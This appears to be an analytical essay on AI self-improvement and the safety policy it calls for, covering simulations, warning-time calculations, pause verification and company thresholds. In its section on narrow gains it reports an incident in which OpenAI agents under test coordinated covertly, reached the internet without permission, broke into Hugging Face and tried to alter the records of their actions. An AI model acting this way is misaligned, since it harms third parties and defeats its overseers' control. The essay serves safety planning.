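Some dependence between the estimates comes from inputs they share. For example, the historical rate of efficiency growth helps determine both the estimated return to research and the estimated time software takes to reach its ceiling. A simulation should draw that rate once per run and use it for both. Otherwise, some runs will assume tenfold yearly growth for one estimate and threefold for the other.

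### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Davidson and Houlden run their model many times with randomly drawn parameters. In the main version, every run begins when AI can replace all of a company's human researchers.

| Parameter | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Return to research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of AI progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
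| Effect of extra parallel labour (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

They then count how often the loop produces at least three or ten years of AI progress in a short period. They attribute half of recent progress to software, so three years of overall progress equals six years of software progress.

| Version | 3 years in one year | 10 years in one year | 3 years in four months | 10 years in four months |
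|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 57% | 18% | 41% | 12% |
| With retraining | 57% | 19% | 41% | 14% |
| With a gradual build-up | 59% | 32% | 48% | 24% |

The simulation draws r and p separately, although r equals p/β. If r is 2, a p of 0.3 implies a β of 0.15, and a p of 0.6 implies a β of 0.3. So for a given r, ideas get harder to find more quickly in runs where extra labour helps more. Davidson and Houlden defend this by saying that their best evidence is about r, so if p is higher than they thought, β must also be higher for r to match the historical data. That is a good reason to treat r and p as independent even though p and β are not.

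The model handles the link between r and the ceiling less well. Within each run, r falls as software approaches the ceiling, but its starting value comes from the same range wherever the ceiling is. Yet Davidson and Houlden used the distance to the ceiling to choose the middle of that range. If they applied the same reasoning to every run, runs with a near ceiling would start with a lower r and runs with a distant ceiling with a higher one. Early fizzles and very large bursts would probably both become more common.

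Davidson and Houlden doubt that a more sophisticated method would change their conclusions much, because they are far more uncertain about the parameters. This is plausible for the three-year result, which hardly depends on the ceiling. But ten years of progress in one year requires both a distant ceiling and returns that stay favourable until software is close to it, so the ten-year result depends more on how the ceiling and the returns are related.

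The version with a gradual build-up gives some idea of that sensitivity. It starts with weaker AI, whose help grows over five years. Because software has more room to improve at that stage, Davidson and Houlden raise the middle value of r to 1.7 and the middle distance to the ceiling to 14 years. The chance of three years of progress in one year barely changes, but the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises from 18 to 32 per cent.

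None of these results covers generality, because the model represents AI's abilities with one number for how good it is at AI research. To include generality, a forecaster has to multiply by the chance that gains carry over to work that is hard to check, given that a burst has happened. If that chance is 50 per cent, the 57 per cent chance of three years of progress in one year falls to about 29 per cent. If it is 80 per cent, the result is about 46 per cent. Both figures are conditional on AI having already replaced every human researcher at the company, so a forecaster who wants a probability for a particular date also has to multiply by the chance that this happens early enough.

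## Which combinations change safety strategy

A forecast matters for safety only if a different forecast would lead someone to act differently. As in the joint forecast above, "fast" means at least a threefold speed-up, "general" means that at least half the gain carries over to work that is hard to check, and a "high" ceiling is at least a millionfold. Most published proposals are designed for fast, general gains with a high ceiling, so advice for the other combinations is largely inferred.

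### Speed and generality set the warning time

Suppose that AI would take 24 months at the old pace to gain some dangerous ability, such as surviving outside its developer's control. If that ability used to improve as fast as AI research ability, and the speed-up stays constant, then

warning time = time at the old pace ÷ (1 + pass-through × (speed-up − 1))

| Speed-up in AI research ability | Warning at a pass-through of 0.1 | Warning at a pass-through of 0.8 |
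|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 22 months | 13 months |
| 4 times | 18 months | 7 months |
| 10 times | 13 months | 3 months |

A tenfold speed-up in AI research with narrow gains leaves about as much warning as a twofold speed-up with broad gains. We therefore can't tell from speed alone whether there is a year to prepare or only a few months.

The ceiling affects the warning time only if the loop runs out of improvements before AI reaches the dangerous ability.

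### Fast and general gains

If a law takes 18 months to draft and pass, then at the old pace of AI progress it comes into force when models are 18 months ahead of the ones legislators studied. If progress becomes four times faster, that gap grows to the equivalent of six years at the old pace.

Some safeguards can speed up along with AI, but many can't. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) compare viruses with vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time. Ord likewise expects automated research to speed up AI's abilities more than it speeds up safety research, deliberation inside companies or society's response.

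He adds two dangers that arise if every new model is a much bigger jump. Society loses the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. A rival a few months behind also falls much further behind in ability, which makes it more likely that one company or country ends up with overwhelming power.

There may be little time to write rules after full automation. Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 18 months if the return to research stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and no other bottleneck appeared. They conclude that governments must prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence arrives.

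This advice hardly depends on the ceiling, unless the ceiling is very low. Davidson and Houlden cite sceptics who expect a burst to bring at most about a year of progress. In that case, automation would bring next year's models forward by some months and then stop helping until more chips arrived.

### Fast but narrow gains

AI could become superhuman in fields such as hacking and mathematics long before it does so in general. Chan and colleagues note that this would give society more time to respond, but network defenders would not get more time. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme to give selected organisations early access to its Mythos Preview model, the model found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities. The bottleneck in defence moved from finding flaws to fixing them. Chan and colleagues think cyber defence might keep pace with attack because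 both are largely digital, but somebody has to install the fixes, including in hospitals and small firms with few technical staff.

Narrow ability can also be enough for a system to escape a test. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete hacking tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with records of their actions. Chan and colleagues suggest running some evaluations on networks with no outside connection. This precaution is worth taking even if the agents have no skill in other fields, such as diplomacy or law.

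Narrow gains could also make companies more secretive. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 AI researchers. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep their best research models internal, and only a fifth expected public release. The most common reasons for secrecy were to avoid helping competitors and to save scarce chips for the company's own research. Some researchers expected companies to sell access because customers know their own fields far better than an AI company does, but that reason is weaker if the model is exceptional only at AI research. Customers would then see modest improvements while progress inside the company was several times faster, so outside auditors would need access to models the company doesn't sell.

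Safety research benefits from narrow gains wherever its results are easy to check. In the Anthropic experiment on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, the score measured how far a method closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance with correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of that gap in a week. Claude agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But the method did not transfer cleanly to production-size models, which is what we would expect from Reed's argument about scores.

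A laboratory with fast, narrow AI should therefore use it heavily to find security flaws, test monitoring systems and review code. Anthropic found that automated review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website. It is much harder to score whether a model has acceptable aims, so narrow gains would leave most of that work to people.

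### Slow gains with a high ceiling

When each model takes many months to build, developers can release it, see what goes wrong and correct the next one. Governments can revise regulation in the same way. This is the best case for learning from experience, but if the ceiling is high, the corrections have to keep working on systems far more capable than the ones people learned from.

It also means more generations in which something can go wrong. Suppose each new model has a 2 per cent chance of passing a serious hidden flaw on to all its successors. The chance that this has happened is about 10 per cent after five generations and about 45 per cent after 30, however many years the process takes. Ord warns that a single unaligned AI could deliberately corrupt every later system, and Anthropic says that today's rare cases of misalignment might become more common and less understood as models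 build their successors.

Slow progress reduces this risk only if people use the time to lower the chance of failure in each generation. Research into alignment methods that still work on much stronger systems therefore gains the most value, along with keeping enough human experts who understand how the systems are built. Chan and colleagues point out that people who stop taking part in the research may lose the skill to find its mistakes.

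### Fast gains with a low ceiling

A slowdown is much easier to plan if it has an end. The number of years it has to last is roughly the room for improvement, in years of progress at the old pace, divided by the pace the rules allow, as a multiple of the old pace.

| Total room for improvement | With no limit | Limited to 3 times the old pace | Limited to the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year of progress | 1 month | 4 months | 1 year |
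| 3 years of progress | 3 months | 1 year | 3 years |
| 10 years of progress | 10 months | 3 years and 4 months | 10 years |

If the ceiling is three years of progress away at the old pace, a limit of three times that pace would spread the burst over a year instead of a single season. Companies could plausibly agree to that. If the ceiling is ten years of progress away, the same limit would have to stay in place for more than three years, through changes of government and the arrival of new competitors.

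Nobody can be sure in advance that the ceiling is low, because a short burst of improvement looks the same at first as the start of a long climb. A sensible rule would set a review date and require evidence of a plateau before the limit lapses. New chips also raise the ceiling while the limit is in force, so there could be more room for improvement after a long software slowdown than before it.

One company pausing alone would gain very little time. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) interprets Anthropic's plan as building the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pausing to use its lead for alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. At ten times the old pace, a month's lead equals ten months of ordinary progress, but a rival still catches up after one month. In the example with three years of room, spreading the burst over a year requires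 nine extra months, so it works only if the other leading companies slow down too.

### The eight combinations

For each combination, the table lists the safety measure whose importance increases most relative to the others. Several measures, such as outside audits, are useful for more than one combination.

| Speed | Generality | Ceiling | Measure that gains most | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | General | High | A verified way to slow every leading company, ready before it is needed | Published proposals |
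| Fast | General | Low | A joint slowdown with a review date after about a year | Inference |
| Fast | Narrow | High | Outside access to internal models, and checkable safety research | Partly inference |
| Fast | Narrow | Low | Faster patching, and delayed release of models that are good at hacking | Inference |
| Slow | General | High | Alignment methods that keep working on far more capable systems | Inference |
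| Slow | General | Low | Help for workers and institutions to adapt to AI close to today's level | Partly inference |
| Slow | Narrow | High | Regular tests of whether gains have started to spread to other abilities | Inference |
| Slow | Narrow | Low | Ordinary security and product rules | Inference |

The sixth row resembles one of three futures Anthropic describes, in which progress stalls and existing AI spreads through the economy. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely but says it would give governments and societies the most time to adapt. In another, AI research becomes mostly automated but people still set its direction. In the third, AI builds its successors by itself. Anthropic expects the skills behind full automation to transfer to the rest of science, so it treats high speed and high generality as arriving together. A forecaster who doubts this should give the third and fourth rows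 more attention than Anthropic does.

The combination that applies can also change over time. A narrow self-improvement loop may broaden if someone finds a better learning method, and a low software ceiling rises when companies buy more chips. Plans that are easy to extend are therefore more useful than plans that fit only one combination perfectly.

### Preparation, speed limits and pauses

Chan and colleagues propose that governments prioritize finding out how far companies have automated their research, developing ways to steer and constrain this automation, and preparing for its effects. For the first priority, they suggest disclosure and placing independent auditors inside some companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants. The first priority is the most robust of the three because it helps people find out which row of the table applies.

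Proposed constraints include safety requirements for continued development, limits on how much AI abilities can rise in a given period, and the option to pause particular research jobs in a data centre. Other proposals are for countries to share incident reports, rehearse a crisis and make clear how they would respond to a rival that suddenly scaled up its automated research. These preparations matter most when gains are fast and general, because a country that fears falling hopelessly behind may be tempted to strike first.

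Ord mentions monthly speed limits too, along with enforced pauses at set levels of ability and bans on some approaches to self-improvement. Neither paper specifies the numbers, which would be hard to choose. Claude gained about one point a month on the Epoch Capabilities Index between early 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8. But estimates of Anthropic's recent acceleration vary so much that a regulator could not tell from them whether a company had broken a limit set at twice that pace.

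A monthly limit also doesn't restrict the size of each step. A company could stay within an average of one point a month by releasing 12 slightly better models in a year, or by working in secret and deploying one much better model in December. Only the first approach gives people a chance to notice problems along the way. A workable rule would therefore need a maximum jump between models and a minimum time between them. Ord's proposal that laboratories report their generation times would provide information about the time between models, but not the size of the jumps.

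Ord gives another reason to regulate the pace directly rather than wait for proof that an explosion has begun. Near the border between explosive and ordinary growth, tiny differences determine what happens later, and measurements of intelligence are too rough to detect them.

Anthropic wants the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. It says it would expect to do so if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-funded laboratories in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions and agree in advance on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

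Verification is the hardest part. Anthropic points out that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and that whoever continues in secret could take the lead. It cites the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a precedent, but adds that such verification systems took decades to build. A loop that improves software on chips a company already owns would be especially hard to detect, because inspectors would need to know what existing data centres are doing and couldn't rely on records of new chip purchases. If the software ceiling is low, controls on new chips would be more useful, since further progress would depend on getting those chips.

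Anthropic says a unilateral pause is possible immediately but would mainly change which company is in front. Its incentives also discourage pausing alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's October filing for a stock-market listing as a sign that it will accept outside evaluators but won't slow down unless the whole industry does. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also treats closing the self-improvement loop as central to its business in the filing, and warns that it will lose to rivals if it fails to close the loop.

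Brinsa notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still called on the industry to slow down in September, naming AI that builds AI as his first concern. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the danger depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. A requirement on all developers is more credible than voluntary restraint by a company that expects to lose by stopping alone.

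### The case against acting early

Delay has drawbacks. If automated research would bring medical treatments sooner, people who could have benefited will suffer or die waiting. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could misuse badly designed controls to slow every company except one it favours. And if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful may take the lead.

The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed disagreed about "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a large response from developers or governments. Interviewees repeatedly raised three difficulties. The more precisely someone defines a threshold, the less closely it matches the danger it stands for. Checking compliance could be extremely difficult, and enforcing it might require an unjustifiable amount of surveillance. A threshold could also be set so early that it blocks useful work, or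 too late to be useful. One former laboratory researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", because they are crude but everybody can see what they require.

Another researcher thought that AI might pass almost any threshold set today without much happening, making the rule look silly in hindsight. Many who doubted red lines preferred mandatory reporting and more visibility into internal models, which would let rules change as evidence came in.

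Sixteen of the 25 interviews also included technical reasons to doubt an explosion, such as limited computing power or the difficulty of recognising a truly original idea before it has produced results. One researcher expected gradual change that everyone could observe, rather than a sudden start to self-improvement. But only two interviewees ruled out an explosion altogether, and 20 of the 25 counted automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

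These proportions are a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and recruited some of the participants through the professional network of an AI safety training programme. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, just before the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, so the sceptics' doubts about speed need updating. METR's criticism of Anthropic's August risk report supports their doubts about thresholds.

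The case against acting early is stronger for expensive measures than for cheap ones. Suppose a verification system would cost $1 billion to build and would prevent $100 billion of harm if gains were fast and general. It is worth building if the chance of fast, general gains is above 1 per cent. A year-long halt that cost $50 billion and prevented the same harm would need a chance above 50 per cent. Someone who puts the chance at 10 per cent should support the verification system and oppose the halt.

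Cheap preparations also tend to take a long time. Nobody can train inspectors, agree on measurements and test a way of pausing data centres within a three-month burst. If governments wait for evidence that justifies a pause before preparing to carry one out, that evidence may come too late to be useful.

### What company thresholds measure

AI companies have their own red lines for automated research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an updated one. Cotra summarises the July version of the policy as requiring that Anthropic observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and that AI, rather than more computing power or other inputs, plausibly be the cause.

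On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on its observations of current ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the company's safety documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was dated the day before. In that documentation, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the documentation covers a single model, while the filing concerns where the company's research is heading.

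Four days before the filing, Cotra argued that Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold. This is less certain for observed progress than for expected progress, because the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate, whereas METR's baseline was a fairly slow period for Anthropic. Part of the doubling may also come from extra experiment compute.

Including expected progress makes the threshold more useful as a warning, since a company can act before the faster models exist. It also makes the threshold harder for outsiders to check, because they can't see the forecasts or most of the evidence behind them.

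Other companies have set different thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set the highest threshold for self-improvement at either a superhuman AI research scientist or a new generation of models produced in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had one threshold for progress substantially faster than the historical rate and another for AI that could do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost.

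| Threshold | Present speed-up | Compounding | Generality | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | Twofold | Partly, through expected progress | No | No |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Fivefold | Partly, because the speed must last for months | No | No |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Yes, without a figure | No | No | No |

Anthropic's threshold refers to overall progress, which in principle covers every ability, but the available measures lean towards tasks with checkable answers. A company could therefore reach the threshold on those tasks alone. A speed-up of 1.8 with broad gains wouldn't reach the threshold, but it would leave less warning of most dangers than a tenfold speed-up with a pass-through of 0.05.

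Companies partly make up for this with separate thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons. Those thresholds can show that a model has gained an ability, but not how soon it will gain the next one. A better early warning would estimate, for each dangerous ability, how many months remain until it reaches the threshold at its current rate of improvement, and how many months the safeguards will take to put in place. The company would have to act when the first number fell below the second.

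Leaving out the ceiling is easier to defend, because nobody can estimate it well and the decision to begin precautions rarely depends on it. The ceiling does matter for deciding when to end them. A company that resumes work just before the fastest progress toward a high ceiling faces a very different risk from one whose progress has reached a plateau, and none of the three thresholds distinguishes these situations.

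### The uncertainty that matters most

Information is valuable for a decision only if it could change the choice. Better defences against hacking are worthwhile whether gains are narrow or general, and auditors inside companies are worthwhile in almost every row of the table. The decision most likely to change is whether to impose a costly, coordinated slowdown.

That decision depends mainly on whether the present speed-up will compound over the next year or two. If it stays near twofold, the dangerous ability in the first example is 13 to 22 months away. That gives developers time to test each model and governments time to finish their preparations, and a pause would be hard to justify on speed alone. If the speed-up grows to tenfold, the ability is only 3 to 13 months away.

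Generality comes second, because it matters much more if the speed-up compounds. The difference between narrow and broad gains is nine months of warning out of nearly two years if the speed-up is twofold, but if it is tenfold, governments could have a year to respond or only about three months, depending on how broad the gains are. The ceiling comes third, unless it is so low that the burst produces only a year or two's worth of ordinary progress.

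Some evidence about compounding already exists in the details of bottlenecks and forecasts that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. Chan and colleagues propose standard reports to governments and outside auditors, which could include such details without making them public. Of the disclosures under discussion, this one would help most in judging whether a slowdown is worth its drawbacks.
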